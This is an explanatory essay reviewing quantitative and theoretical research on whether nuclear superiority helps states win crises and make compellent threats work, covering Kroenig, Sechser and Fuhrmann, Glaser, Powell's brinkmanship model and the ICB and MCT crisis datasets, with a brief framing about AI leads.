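# Does nuclear superiority win crises and make threats work? The quantitative evidence and what it implies for a state with an AI lead

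## What would it mean for nuclear superiority to win a crisis?

Nuclear superiority means having more nuclear warheads than an opponent. Scholars of international security have long disputed whether it helps a state prevail in a confrontation short of war. For decades they argued from theory and from archival records of a few famous crises. Since 2009 they have also compiled lists of crises and military threats, recorded who got what they wanted, and checked whether the side with the nuclear advantage did better. The answer matters to governments deciding how many warheads to build. It also bears on whether a lead in artificial intelligence could give a state similar leverage, because there is no series of past AI confrontations to study.

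Whether nuclear superiority helps a state win crises is still disputed. People who think it does point to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Sino-Soviet border conflict of 1969, the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 and the Kargil crisis between India and Pakistan in 1999. *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026), a paper from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reexamines the same four cases and argues that these advocates have neglected or misread the documents. Some of the disagreement is about history, but a good deal of it is about what counts as an advantage and what counts as winning.

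### Threats and arsenals

Coercion is the use of threats to change or prevent another state's action. The coercer hopes never to carry out the threat. In *Nuclear Coercion and Nuclear Skepticism*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) compare it to a parent's threat to withhold a toy. In 1956, for example, the Soviet Union threatened Britain and France with force unless they stopped their military operations at the Suez Canal.

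The strategist Thomas Schelling divided coercion into two kinds in 1960. Deterrence is a threat meant to stop a state from doing something it has not yet done, as when Zhou Enlai, China's premier, warned the United States in 1950 not to cross the 38th parallel into North Korea. American forces crossed it anyway. Compellence is a threat meant to make a state change the status quo, as when Robert Kennedy, the US attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador in October 1962 that the missiles in Cuba had to go. Some writers use "coercion" to mean only compellence, as Sechser and Fuhrmann do when they conclude that nuclear weapons are useful for deterrence but not for "coercion".

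Whether a threat is deterrent or compellent depends on whose status quo one accepts. Washington saw its threats against China in the 1950s as deterrent because it wanted to protect Taiwan, while Beijing saw them as compellent because it believed Washington was forcing the island's separation on it. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, settles such cases by classifying a threat as compellent if the target has to make a material change to comply. He also finds compellence more practical to study because its success is easier to identify. When a state withdraws its troops after a demand, the change is visible and probably unplanned, whereas a state that stays put after a deterrent threat may never have meant to move.

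A crisis is broader than a threat. In *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001*, Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2003) say a state is in crisis when its top leaders perceive a threat to basic values, limited time to respond and a high probability of military hostilities. A standard example is the Berlin Blockade of 1948–49, when the Soviet Union cut the land routes into the western half of the city.

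The Berlin blockade was also a crisis under nuclear monopoly, meaning that only one of the two opponents had nuclear weapons. The United States had the bomb in 1948 and the Soviet Union did not test one until the following year, yet Moscow kept the blockade up for nearly a year. Superiority, by contrast, usually describes two nuclear-armed states with unequal arsenals. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, but the Soviets had enough to do terrible damage.

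Second-strike capability makes such inequality hard to interpret. A state has this capability when its forces can survive a first strike and still retaliate with devastating effect. If both sides have it, each can destroy the other even after absorbing an attack, so it is not obvious what advantage extra warheads give. Both superpowers had it by the 1973 war, partly because each kept missile submarines at sea that the other could not sink all at once. A state with a small, exposed arsenal, by contrast, may feel pressure to fire early, before it loses the chance.

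### Having the bomb, having more of them, threatening to use them

People who ask whether nuclear weapons win crises may be asking any of three things.

- Does having nuclear weapons help? To find out, a researcher compares armed states with unarmed ones. The unarmed do not always yield: Vietnam fought nuclear-armed China in 1979.
- Does having more of them help? This calls for comparing larger arsenals with smaller ones, above all where both sides are armed, as in Cuba.
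- Does threatening to use them help? Only cases in which a state invoked its nuclear weapons can answer this, and there are very few. The Soviet threat over Suez is one candidate.

The answers to these questions can differ. A state's first bomb could transform its bargaining position even if its thousandth added nothing. A large arsenal could make opponents more cautious in general without helping its owner force one of them to give up a province. Nuclear weapons could also influence a crisis in which nobody explicitly threatens to use them. *Standoffs*, a study of nuclear weapons in crisis bargaining, notes that states have rarely paired a compellent demand with an explicit nuclear threat, but that many scholars believe the weapons give their owners leverage even when nobody mentions them.

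The two best-known results in the field address different questions that are easy to confuse. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, found that states with more warheads than their opponents were more likely to win nuclear crises. Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, found that compellent threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. The first study compared arsenal sizes, while the second compared states with and without nuclear weapons. The threats in the second study were of military force in general, seldom of nuclear attack. The studies also used different lists of events.

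### A list of crises and a list of demands

Kroenig's evidence comes from the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project, which Michael Brecher and Jonathan Wilkenfeld started in 1975. According to the project's *Project Info*, scholars at the time had little systematic knowledge of crises outside Europe or of crises that weak states faced. The 2003 edition covers 1918 to 2001 and has 434 international crises and 956 participants. The current release, *Version 16*, goes up to 2021 and has 512 crises and 1,131 participants.

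For every participant the coders record an outcome:

| Outcome | What it means | Example from the codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Victory | The state achieved its basic goals | The United States, Britain and France in the Berlin Blockade |
| Compromise | It achieved them in part | Egypt, Israel and the Soviet Union in the War of Attrition, 1969–70 |
| Stalemate | Nothing changed, or the result was unclear | Saudi Arabia, Jordan, Egypt and Yemen in the Yemen war crisis of 1962–63 |
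| Defeat | It yielded or surrendered | Pakistan in the Bangladesh crisis of 1971 |

These are judgements about each state's own goals, and the codebook's examples rely heavily on how the participants saw the result. A state can therefore win by achieving a modest goal, or be scored as compromising after achieving part of an ambitious one. A victory also doesn't show that a threat produced it. As Sechser points out, the ICB list includes the American decision to give aid to Greece and Turkey in 1947 and North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, and neither involved a coercive demand.

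Sechser built the Militarized Compellent Threats (MCT) dataset of 210 episodes from 1918 to 2001 to isolate the demands. An episode qualifies if one state explicitly demands that another make a material change to the status quo and threatens, in words or through visible military moves, to take military action if the target refuses. He excludes demands on rebels and terrorist groups, threats between states already at war, and cases in which the challenger seized the thing it wanted before asking for it. He includes probable bluffs because the target could not have known they were bluffs.

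A threat succeeds here if the target complies, and Sechser codes compliance as full, partial or none. He records separately whether the challenger got its way by fighting. The American demand that Iraq leave Kuwait in 1990 therefore counts as a failed threat, because Iraq rejected it and the coalition had to drive Iraq out. Targets complied in full in 87 of the 210 episodes, about 41 percent.

Even with generous matching, Sechser could pair only 117 of the 435 ICB crises with an episode in his own data. Switching from one list to the other changes both the events studied and the definition of success.

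### How a crisis becomes a statistic

Two invented states, Norland with 300 warheads and Sudland with 100, quarrel over an island, and Sudland backs down. Researchers usually record such a crisis as two directed dyads, each pairing one state with its opponent and describing the crisis from that state's side.

| Seen from | Own warheads | Opponent's warheads | Nuclear ratio | Superior? | Victory? |
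|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norland | 300 | 100 | 0.75 | Yes | Yes |
| Sudland | 100 | 300 | 0.25 | No | No |

The nuclear ratio is a state's share of the pair's combined warheads. The last column allows only "yes" or "no", so compromise, stalemate and defeat all count as "no". ICB's own list of pairs is undirected, so anyone who wants rows like these has to construct them.

With enough such rows, one can ask whether "superior" and "victory" go together. The usual tool is probit regression, a method for outcomes that either happen or do not. It gives each factor a weight, adds the weights into a score, and converts the score into a probability using the bell curve:

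probability of victory = Φ(a + b × superiority + c × other factors)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the score, so the result always falls between 0 and 1. Suppose the other factors add up to zero, *a* is −1 and *b* is 1.2. Sudland, which lacks superiority, has a score of −1 and a 16 percent chance of victory. Norland, which has superiority, has a score of 0.2 and a 58 percent chance. The same weight adds fewer percentage points for a state whose chance is already very low. If the state's score is −2.5 without superiority, gaining it raises the chance of victory from under 1 percent to about 10 percent.

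Researchers include the other factors to compare like with like. If Norland also has the bigger army, its army may have won the island, and a researcher who leaves armies out of the model would attribute the win to warheads. But researchers can only adjust for what somebody has measured, and some factors, such as leaders' determination, are very hard to measure.

The weight of 1.2 is an estimate, and chance could have produced it. Its standard error of 0.5 describes how far such an estimate would typically stray by chance. The p-value is the probability that chance would produce an association at least this strong if superiority made no difference. Here it is about 1.6 percent, or p = 0.016. Researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05. A low p-value does not mean that the effect is large, that superiority caused the victory, or that the theory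 has a 98.4 percent chance of being right.

All this assumes that each row is a separate piece of evidence, but the two rows for the island crisis are not. Once we know from Norland's row that it won, Sudland's row adds almost nothing. Clustered standard errors correct for this by grouping rows from the same crisis and allowing for the connection between them. The weight stays at 1.2, but its standard error might rise from 0.5 to 0.7, which would raise p from 0.016 to about 0.087. The result would then no longer be statistically significant, even though the data are the same.

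Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, apply the point to Kroenig's data, where 52 rows form 26 pairs. They add that the standard correction works well only with many groups. With a few dozen, it still tends to understate the uncertainty.

### Why there is so little to count

Kroenig tried to include every crisis between nuclear powers from 1945 to 2001, so his 26 pairs are not a sample from a larger set. Only ten states have built nuclear weapons, and most of them have rarely faced another nuclear power in a crisis. The 26 pairs come from just 20 crises. The Soviet Union was a party to 15 of them, usually against the United States. Four more were between India and Pakistan, and the remaining one was between the United States and China over Taiwan, beginning in 1995. Grouping the two rows of each pair does not correct for the same states appearing in many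 crises. If American and Soviet leaders learned from Berlin how to behave over Cuba, those crises are not independent either. Anything peculiar to the Soviet Union can also be mistaken for an effect of warhead numbers.

The MCT data include more episodes, but not many more of the relevant kind. A nuclear-armed challenger threatened a target without nuclear weapons in only 33 of the 210.

We can't learn whether nuclear superiority wins crises from actual nuclear use. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) notes that nuclear weapons have been used in only one conflict, the Second World War, and that Japan did not know they existed, so the prospect of a nuclear attack could not have coerced it beforehand. Since then, nuclear use has been even remotely plausible in only a handful of crises.

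When Brecher and Wilkenfeld released their 2003 edition, they warned that new information had substantially changed the coding of some cases, though they did not expect the overall trends to change. That expectation is reasonable for 956 participants, but with only 26 pairs, two or three recoded outcomes could matter a good deal.

The crises also differ greatly. Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, note that scholars count the Berlin crises, the war in Angola and the 1970 dispute over a Soviet submarine base at Cienfuegos, Cuba, all as nuclear crises. They argue that superiority should help where one side could gain by striking first and leaders have little control over escalation, and should be irrelevant where neither condition holds. They expect crises with neither condition to be fairly common in the data, because leaders enter these safer crises more readily.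 If they are right, the average effect of superiority across all nuclear crises depends heavily on how many of the safer ones a researcher includes.

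## Why might the larger arsenal win, and why might it not matter?

When two states both have second-strike capability, launching a nuclear strike would be suicidal for either one, so its opponent has little reason to believe a threat to do so. The larger arsenal therefore appears to give no advantage. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, calls the difficulty of making such threats believable the credibility problem and reads much of deterrence theory as an effort to solve it.

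A government can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, but it can credibly make an unintended one more likely, for example by putting its forces on alert or sending ships to confront the other side's. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Thomas Schelling (1980) calls this kind of brinkmanship "the threat that leaves something to chance". A commander may misread a signal, or a skirmish may spread. Both sides share the danger, and the one that can bear less of it gives way.

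### Bidding up the risk

In the model, two states take turns choosing whether to concede or escalate. Each escalation exposes both states to a greater chance of accidental nuclear war than the one before. The crisis ends when one state concedes or an accidental war starts.

How long a state holds out depends on what three outcomes are worth to it: winning (*w*), submitting (*s*) and disaster (*d*). Suppose it expects the opponent to concede if it escalates once more, and escalating carries a risk *r* of disaster. Submitting gives it *s* for certain. Escalating gives it *d* with probability *r* and *w* otherwise, which is worth (1 − r)w + rd on average. The two options are equally good when

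s = (1 − r)w + rd

and solving for *r* gives the greatest risk worth running:

R = (w − s)/(w − d)

R is the state's resolve, which Powell defines as the maximum risk of suffering a nuclear strike that the state will run to prevail. The numerator is the stakes, or how much better winning is than submitting. The denominator is how much better winning is than disaster. A state will run more risk if it has more to gain, and less if the disaster would be worse.

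Kroenig added warhead numbers to the formula by arguing that they affect *d*. A larger arsenal can destroy more of the opponent's cities, which makes disaster worse for the opponent. It can also destroy more of the opponent's weapons before they are launched, which makes disaster less bad for its owner. The stronger state's resolve therefore rises relative to the weaker state's. Kroenig developed the argument in a 2018 book, *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy*, and defended it against three reviewers in a forum by Goldgeier, Glaser and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 25*.

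Take Norland and Sudland again, with their 300 and 100 warheads and their disputed island. Both value winning at 1 and submitting at −1. A nuclear war would be worth −10 to Norland and −20 to Sudland. Norland's resolve is 2/11, or about 18 percent, and Sudland's is 2/21, or about 9.5 percent. If the risk starts at 3 percent and rises by three points each turn, the crisis goes like this:

| Turn | Who moves | Risk of escalating | Resolve | Choice |
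|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Norland | 3% | 18% | Escalates |
| 2 | Sudland | 6% | 9.5% | Escalates |
| 3 | Norland | 9% | 18% | Escalates |
| 4 | Sudland | 12% | 9.5% | Concedes |

Norland gets the island if the accident doesn't happen first. Winning this way is dangerous, because the chance of an accident over the three escalations is about 17 percent.

Sudland would also have avoided this crisis had it known Norland's resolve. Each state escalated in the hope that the other was about to quit. Powell shows that if both sides know which of them is more resolute, the less resolute one never escalates, because it would run risks and still lose. Crises therefore occur in the model only when the states are uncertain about which is more resolute. This makes the model harder to test, since a large and well-known nuclear advantage might settle disputes before they become crises.

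Brinkmanship does not require reckless leaders. Powell complains that scholars have cited leaders' caution as evidence against the model, which assumes only that leaders dislike backing down even more than they dislike the risk of war. He points to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who concluded from his study of the Cuban missile crisis that senior officials thought war could come without anyone deciding on it, accepted some risk of that, and deliberately used the risk to pressure Moscow.

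A state with greater resolve may still be less safe. Powell applied the model to American missile defenses against a small nuclear state. Defenses would make *d* less bad for the United States, so the small state would be more likely to back down. But the United States would also press harder in crises. Powell concluded that the risk of nuclear weapons striking American territory would probably rise unless the defenses were extremely effective.

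### Stakes can cancel the advantage

Now suppose that Sudland has governed the island for a century and that losing it would bring down the government. Submitting is worth −3 to Sudland instead of −1, while war is still worth −20. Sudland's resolve rises to 4/21, or about 19 percent. That is slightly more than Norland's 18 percent, so Sudland can outlast Norland even though Norland has three times as many warheads.

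Kroenig can accept this, because he claims that superiority helps when other things are equal. But other things may differ systematically. Robert Jervis, a Columbia political scientist who became the best-known critic of nuclear superiority, argued that the side defending the status quo usually cares more, and that mutual vulnerability magnifies its advantage. According to *Just Like Yesterday?*, a 2023 review essay on the debate, this is because a stronger army could make up for weaker resolve before nuclear weapons, but if neither side can win the war, only their resolve can give one of them an advantage. The essay also gives the standard objection to this view, which is that both sides in a crisis often believe they are defending the status quo.

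### When both sides can be destroyed

Jervis had a more basic objection to superiority, which was that neither superpower could protect itself in an all-out war, so neither could win. The formula partly supports this conclusion. Suppose the war is ten times worse for both states, with *d* at −100 for Norland and −200 for Sudland, and Sudland's *s* is back at −1. Norland's resolve then falls to about 2 percent and Sudland's to about 1 percent. Norland will still run twice the risk that Sudland will, but the gap between them has shrunk from almost nine percentage points to one, and no leader in a crisis can estimate the chance of accidental war that finely.

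Charles Glaser, a leading theorist of mutual assured destruction (the condition in which both sides have second-strike capability), goes further in his contribution to Goldgeier and colleagues, where he doubts that the two values of *d* would differ at all. Kroenig measures damage by the warheads that land, the cities hit and the people killed. Glaser thinks these are good measures for small attacks, since ten warheads are worse than one. But after tens of explosions on major cities and transport hubs, and certainly after hundreds, a modern economy may collapse, and further warheads would then add little damage. Even if one country were measurably less ruined, Glaser argues, both would have suffered so much that the difference would "likely pale in comparison", and they might not feel that either had an advantage.

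Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist of the 1950s and 1960s, gave the classic reply when he described the possible results of nuclear war as "tragic, but distinguishable". One war can be a catastrophe and still be much less bad than another. Kroenig makes the same point against Glaser. He questions why the threshold should be tens or hundreds of warheads, when millions of people would survive such an attack and a larger one would kill many of them. He says that officials have a duty to protect those people, and that he would personally prefer a chance at survival.

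This is a reasonable answer to the claim that the differences do not exist, but it is less convincing on whether they affect bargaining. Kroenig compares a crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. He thinks the driver of the smaller car will probably give way, although a collision would be bad for both drivers. T. Negeen Pegahi of the US Naval War College asked why a smaller repair bill would make the driver of the larger car more willing to risk death. A government can care a great deal about saving ten million citizens in a war and still back down in a crisis because it might lose fifty million.

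Kroenig also asks how much risk leaders would run beyond Glaser's threshold, and says it can't be zero because the superpowers did run risks. But Glaser's argument doesn't require it to be zero. If *d* were −100 for both sides, each would still have a resolve of about 2 percent at the original stakes, and the side with more at stake would run more risk.

Glaser and Kroenig also disagree about how nuclear war would affect the climate. Glaser cites research finding that smoke from a large nuclear war would cool the planet for more than a decade, which would further reduce the difference between the two sides' outcomes. Kroenig responds with a 2018 modeling study that found no such effect, but that study simulated a regional exchange, so it cannot settle what would follow a war between the superpowers.

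Kroenig's better evidence is how governments have behaved. A few dozen warheads on submarines would have given the United States a second-strike capability, but it built thousands. Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger worried about losing superiority in the early 1970s, when by Kroenig's count the Soviet Union had more than ten thousand warheads. If theorists are right that the extra weapons were useless, American officials misunderstood their own arsenal for decades. That is possible, and buying a weapon does not show that it wins crises. But leaders who believe in superiority may act more boldly when they have it, and their opponents may act more cautiously, so the belief alone could produce some of the effect.

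According to the Stimson Center paper, Kroenig contradicts himself by saying that superiority comes from being able to destroy the enemy's weapons but measuring it in civilian deaths. This objection seems mistaken, because destroying the enemy's weapons is how a state would reduce deaths among its own people. Pegahi's objection that the measure ignores population size is stronger. In a war between a country of a billion people and one of 100 million, the larger might lose 34 million people and the smaller 33 million. Kroenig's measure would rate the smaller country superior, even though it would lose a third of its population and the larger one about 3 percent.

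The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Glaser accepts that a nuclear advantage improves a state's bargaining position when the opponent cannot destroy that state, as North Korea cannot destroy the United States. He complains that this part of Kroenig's theory is not new. Kroenig took the remark as a major concession and added that, by Glaser's own admission, no American nuclear relationship today amounts to mutual assured destruction. That second claim overstates Glaser's position. Glaser was describing what would follow from Kroenig's estimate that a Russian retaliatory strike would destroy 12 American cities, and he thinks such estimates leave out most of the damage.

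So a good deal depends on whether second-strike forces stay survivable. *Just Like Yesterday?* reports an argument by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that survivability has varied over time and that better accuracy, sensors, data processing and artificial intelligence are now eroding it. If they are right, a state could use technology to escape mutual destruction, and according to Glaser's own reasoning, it would then have a bargaining advantage.

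### Why a nuclear threat may be a poor way to get something

Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a compellent threat is more likely to work if the challenger could seize the disputed object itself, or if carrying out the threat would do the challenger little harm. In their theory, nuclear weapons meet neither condition, whether or not the opponent can retaliate.

If Norland has a strong navy and marines, it can tell Sudland to leave the island or be thrown off it. Norland gets the island either way, so Sudland gains little by refusing. Norland's warheads can wreck the island or kill people in Sudland's cities, but they can't seize the island and hold it.

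Using nuclear weapons would also have serious consequences for Norland, even against a country that could not strike back, because other governments would be horrified and might cut off trade or arm themselves against Norland. *Compelling with the Bomb?* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) summarizes the rest of the argument, which is that states making compellent threats rarely have major interests at stake and usually have enough conventional force to get what they want. Sudland can therefore reasonably doubt that Norland would accept the consequences of a nuclear attack to get an island. It would have much less reason to doubt a nuclear threat if it were planning to invade Norland, because a state fighting for survival will accept harm that it would never accept for a minor gain. This is why Sechser and Fuhrmann can think nuclear weapons useful for deterrence and nearly useless for compellence.

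Sechser and Fuhrmann disagree most sharply with brinkmanship theory when only one side has nuclear weapons. Say Sudland has none, so the worst outcome for Norland is international outrage, worth −3. The formula gives Norland a resolve of 2/4, or 50 percent, so it should win easily. Sechser and Fuhrmann would expect Norland's warheads to make no difference. A defender of brinkmanship could reply that the formula does not apply, because a crisis with a country without nuclear weapons creates little risk of an accidental nuclear attack. But then the theory gives no reason to expect a nuclear monopoly to help.

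Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that a nuclear threat could work if the challenger's conventional forces were too weak, if the stakes were extremely high, or if nuclear first use became much less damaging to the challenger, but they think such conditions are very rare. Downes and Glaser agree, but point out that these are the conditions under which a state would resort to a nuclear threat. They also expect the nuclear balance to matter most when the threat surprises the target, as it did Japan in 1945, because a target that saw the threat coming has already taken it into account when deciding to stand firm.

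### What to look for in the data

The theories lead to different expectations about who should win:

| | Both states have nuclear weapons | Only the challenger has them |
|---|---|---|
| Kroenig | The state with more warheads wins more often, and a bigger gap helps more | Outside his test, though his reasoning favors the challenger |
| Jervis and Glaser | Warhead numbers stop mattering once both have second-strike capability, and the side with more at stake tends to win | The challenger may have an advantage if nuclear use is a real possibility |
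| Sechser and Fuhrmann | A larger arsenal does not help compellent threats | Its compellent threats work no better than those of non-nuclear states |

A finding that states with more warheads win more crises would fit Kroenig's theory but would not rule out the others. Glaser observes that the serious crises between the United States and the Soviet Union, including Berlin and Cuba, came before mutual assured destruction was clearly in place, which he dates to between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s. He could therefore accept that the larger arsenal helped in those crises. Sechser and Fuhrmann could also accept the finding if the winners were mostly states keeping what they already had. To tell the theories apart, a researcher would need crises in which both sides had similar stakes and secure arsenals of different sizes, and would need to know which side was demanding a change.

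## Do states with more warheads win nuclear crises?

Scholars looked for the effect of nuclear superiority in documents before anyone analyzed crises statistically. *Nuclear Blackmail and Nuclear Balance* (Betts 1987) used declassified files to reconstruct how leaders reasoned when they considered nuclear threats. Its cases run from the Berlin blockade of 1948 to the Carter Doctrine of 1980, in which the United States declared it would use force to keep outside powers from controlling the Persian Gulf. Betts classed Korea, Suez and the Sino-Soviet border clashes as lower-risk cases, and the later Berlin crises, the Cuban missile crisis and the 1973 Middle East war as higher-risk ones.

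Betts considered whether the side with more at stake or the side with the stronger nuclear force held out longer in these crises, and found neither explanation satisfactory. The explanation based on nuclear strength works best if the United States was fairly safe from Soviet attack in the 1950s, but Betts calls that golden age a myth. American presidents also didn't behave as either explanation would suggest. According to Betts, they were not consciously bluffing when they made nuclear threats, but they were not prepared to face the consequences if the threats failed. If he is right, they had not done the calculation that brinkmanship theory attributes to them.

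Files like these can show how a president reasoned, but they can't show whether the better-armed side usually wins.

### What a monopoly is worth

*Winning with the bomb* (Beardsley and Asal 2009) gave an early statistical answer, using ICB data for 1945 to 2000. It starts from a puzzle: nuclear weapons make all-out war much worse but also less likely, so they could raise or lower the expected harm from a crisis.

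Suppose a conventional war would do 10 units of damage to a state and has a 20 percent chance of happening. The expected damage is 2. If the opponent then acquires nuclear weapons, an all-out war would do 1,000 units of damage. If the probability of that war is 1 percent, the expected damage rises to 10 and the state has more reason to back down. If the probability is 0.1 percent, the expected damage falls to 1 and the state has less reason to back down. We can't tell from theory alone which will happen.

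The data supported the first possibility. Nuclear-armed states were more likely to win when the opponent had no nuclear weapons, and these crises were much shorter than crises between two non-nuclear states. The advantage shrank or vanished when both sides had nuclear weapons. Downes and Glaser count 79 dyads in the study with at least one nuclear power, drawn from 36 crises.

This result is limited evidence about superiority, mainly because Beardsley and Asal record only whether each side has the bomb. They put the United States and the Soviet Union of 1962 in the same category, despite their very unequal arsenals. They also count a state as prevailing if it gains concessions or its opponent drops its demands, which is easier than achieving all of its basic goals. Nuclear powers also tend to be large countries with strong armies, so their crises with non-nuclear states are often lopsided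 in other ways.

### Fourteen wins against four

Kroenig looked only at crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. His 20 crises produce 26 pairs of states, or 52 directed dyads, because some crises involved more than two nuclear powers. The Soviet Union, for example, faced both the United States and Britain over Berlin.

The raw counts are simple enough to check by hand:

| | Won | Did not win | Share that won |
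|---|---|---|---|
| State with more warheads | 14 | 12 | 54% |
| State with fewer warheads | 4 | 22 | 15% |

If warheads made no difference, the 18 wins would be expected to split about nine and nine. A gap at least as wide as 14 to 4 would occur by chance about four times in a thousand (p = 0.004). The 95 percent confidence intervals, which are the ranges of underlying success rates that fit the counts reasonably well, are roughly 35 to 71 percent for superior states and 6 to 34 percent for inferior ones. These calculations treat the 52 rows as separate pieces of evidence, which Higgins and colleagues object to.

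Nearly half of the superior states failed to win, so the table does not support the idea that a larger arsenal guarantees success. The 26 pairs produced only 18 wins, so neither state won in at least eight of them. This means that some of the 22 inferior states that did not win did not lose either. Historians also dispute several of the outcomes.

Kroenig decides which state is superior by comparing each state's own warheads with its opponent's, leaving out those of allies. Britain therefore counts as inferior to the Soviet Union over Berlin, even though it had the protection of the American arsenal. If anything, this would work against his argument, because a British success alongside the United States would count as a win for the inferior side. In the forum by Goldgeier and colleagues, Rachel Whitlark of the Georgia Institute of Technology points out that Kroenig lists France as a nuclear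 state from 1960, although it had no operational warheads until 1964. She doubts that this affects his overall findings.

### From 54 and 15 percent to 64 and 6

The superior states in the raw table may have won for some other reason, so Kroenig also ran a probit regression. In his model, a superior state has a 64 percent chance of victory and an inferior one has a 6 percent chance. That is a difference of about 1.9 on the probit scale, which is a very large effect.

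The adjusted gap is also much larger than the raw one. Superior states won 3.5 times as often as inferior states in the table, but more than ten times as often after adjustment (64 percent against 6 percent). *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, the statistical chapter of Kroenig's 2018 book, reports that superior states are "over ten times more likely" to achieve their basic goals. Adjustment can legitimately widen a gap. If the few inferior winners had other advantages, such as fighting close to home, an inferior state without them would have won less than 15 percent of the time. But the ratio is very sensitive to the 6 percent estimate. If the true figure were 12 percent, "over ten times" would become about five, though superiority would still make a big difference. Four inferior winners are too few for any model to distinguish 6 percent from 12 with much confidence.

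Kroenig also tested whether the size of the advantage mattered, by replacing the yes-or-no measure with the nuclear ratio. He found that a higher ratio went with a higher probability of victory.

Fanlo and Sukin (2023) challenged this part of the result. They also analyzed crises between nuclear-armed states, and found that superiority is associated with victory when the two arsenals are of similar size but gives no advantage when one is far larger. They argue that a much weaker state will normally give in before a crisis starts, unless giving in would threaten its existence, so the weak states that do enter crises are unusually determined. Fanlo and Sukin agree with Kroenig that superiority and victory go together in some crises. They disagree with him about whether a state that already has the larger arsenal gains by extending its lead, which is the question its government faces when deciding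 whether to build more.

### What else seemed to matter

The variables that Kroenig added to his model are interesting in their own right, because some of them stand for rival theories.

States were more likely to win crises that were closer to their own territory. Kroenig used proximity as a sign of political stakes, reasoning that governments care more about what happens nearby, so this result gives some support to Jervis's view that the side with more at stake tends to win. But gravity, a measure of how serious a threat the crisis posed to the state, made no clear difference. This somewhat weakens the case for the stakes theory, since gravity seems to be a more direct measure of stakes than proximity. Gravity may also be less reliable, though, because coders have to judge how threatened a government felt rather than measure a distance.

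Conventional military capabilities made no clear difference either. This gives Kroenig only weak support for attributing the outcomes to the nuclear balance rather than the size of armies. Failing to find an effect in 26 pairs is weak evidence that none exists, and overall military strength is a crude guide to who could win a fight over a particular place. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that nuclear powers can sometimes coerce each other by threatening a limited conventional success, and that nuclear superiority should have only a limited role. In that account, coercion depends on whether a state can take a particular objective without crossing the opponent's threshold for escalation, which a national total of military power doesn't measure.

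Second-strike capability was statistically significant in only one of Kroenig's models. This variable matters most to his critics, who claim that warhead numbers make no difference once both sides can retaliate. Testing that claim requires comparing the effect of superiority in crises where both sides could retaliate with its effect in crises where one could not. Adding second-strike capability as one more factor instead tests whether states that can retaliate win more often, and it treats the effect of superiority as the same in every crisis.

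### Two superpowers over forty years

Comparing crises between the same two rivals as their warhead balance shifts holds many other factors constant. The United States had far more warheads than the Soviet Union until the early 1970s, and the Soviet Union overtook it late in that decade. Kroenig found that the United States won five of the six crises in which it led by at least 10,000 warheads and none of the three in which it was behind.

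This pattern is striking for so few cases. If five American wins were spread at random among nine crises, all five would land in the group of six only about one time in 21. The comparison also avoids some of the full table's problems, since it doesn't mix superpower confrontations with crises between India and Pakistan.

Its weakness is that the two groups come from different periods. All three crises in which the United States was behind took place between 1979 and 1984, while those in which it had a big lead were mostly in the 1960s and early 1970s. Anything else that changed between those periods could explain the difference just as well. For instance, the Soviet navy and air transport fleet had grown, and the United States had lost the Vietnam War.

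The crises also differed in kind. Two of the three in which the United States was behind were Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise that alarmed some Soviet officials, and a 1984 dispute over whether the Soviet Union was shipping MiG-21 fighters to Nicaragua. In the forum by Goldgeier and colleagues, Charles Glaser says he would not count either as a nuclear crisis, nor would he count the Congo crisis of 1964, the Cienfuegos submarine base dispute or the war in Angola. He thinks the chance that any of these would lead to nuclear war was too small to have influenced American and Soviet decisions, and he notes that Betts did not study them either. Excluding Able Archer and Nicaragua leaves only one crisis in which the United States was behind.

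Kroenig includes every crisis in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so he can't pick the cases that suit him. Including irrelevant crises should also usually make a real effect look weaker. If warheads had nothing to do with who won in Angola, adding Angola to the data adds noise. But the sample is too small for noise to average out, so a handful of irrelevant crises that the side with more warheads happened to win could strengthen the result considerably.

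### Further checks, and a book

In one check of whether his finding depended on his choice of sample, Kroenig expanded the data to 709 dyads by including states without nuclear weapons, and superiority was still associated with victory. The larger sample makes the finding less dependent on 26 pairs, but it also counts every nuclear power that confronts a non-nuclear state as superior. The result could therefore come largely from nuclear monopoly, which Beardsley and Asal had already found to be an advantage. If so, it would provide little evidence about whether 20,000 warheads are better than 10,000.

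He also used a statistical model that allows for the fact that states choose which crises to enter, and reported that the finding held.

Kroenig's 2018 book uses the same crises, so its statistics are not independent confirmation. Its chapter *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes* does add data on delivery vehicles, the missiles and aircraft that carry warheads to their targets. Elsewhere in the book, Kroenig estimates the damage that nuclear wars would do, argues that American superiority has not driven other countries to seek the bomb, and recounts the four crises that advocates of superiority usually cite, from Cuba to Kargil.

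The damage estimates were meant to show that the state with more warheads would suffer less in a war. Glaser notes in the forum that they cover today's forces, not those of the United States and the Soviet Union at the height of the Cold War. Most of the crises in the data set come from the Cold War, so the book doesn't show that the state with more warheads would have suffered less in a war during the crises it uses as evidence.

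The case studies matter because statistics can't show what leaders were thinking. If the theory is right, the records should show leaders of the stronger state saying they could press harder because they had more weapons. Kroenig offers four quotations from the Cuban missile crisis and describes them as close to "smoking gun" evidence. T. Negeen Pegahi examined each quotation and found that in only one does an American leader refer to an American nuclear advantage. In two others, Americans guess at its effect on the Soviets. The fourth compares the casualties the United States would suffer in 1962 with those it would suffer in a later war, not with Soviet casualties.

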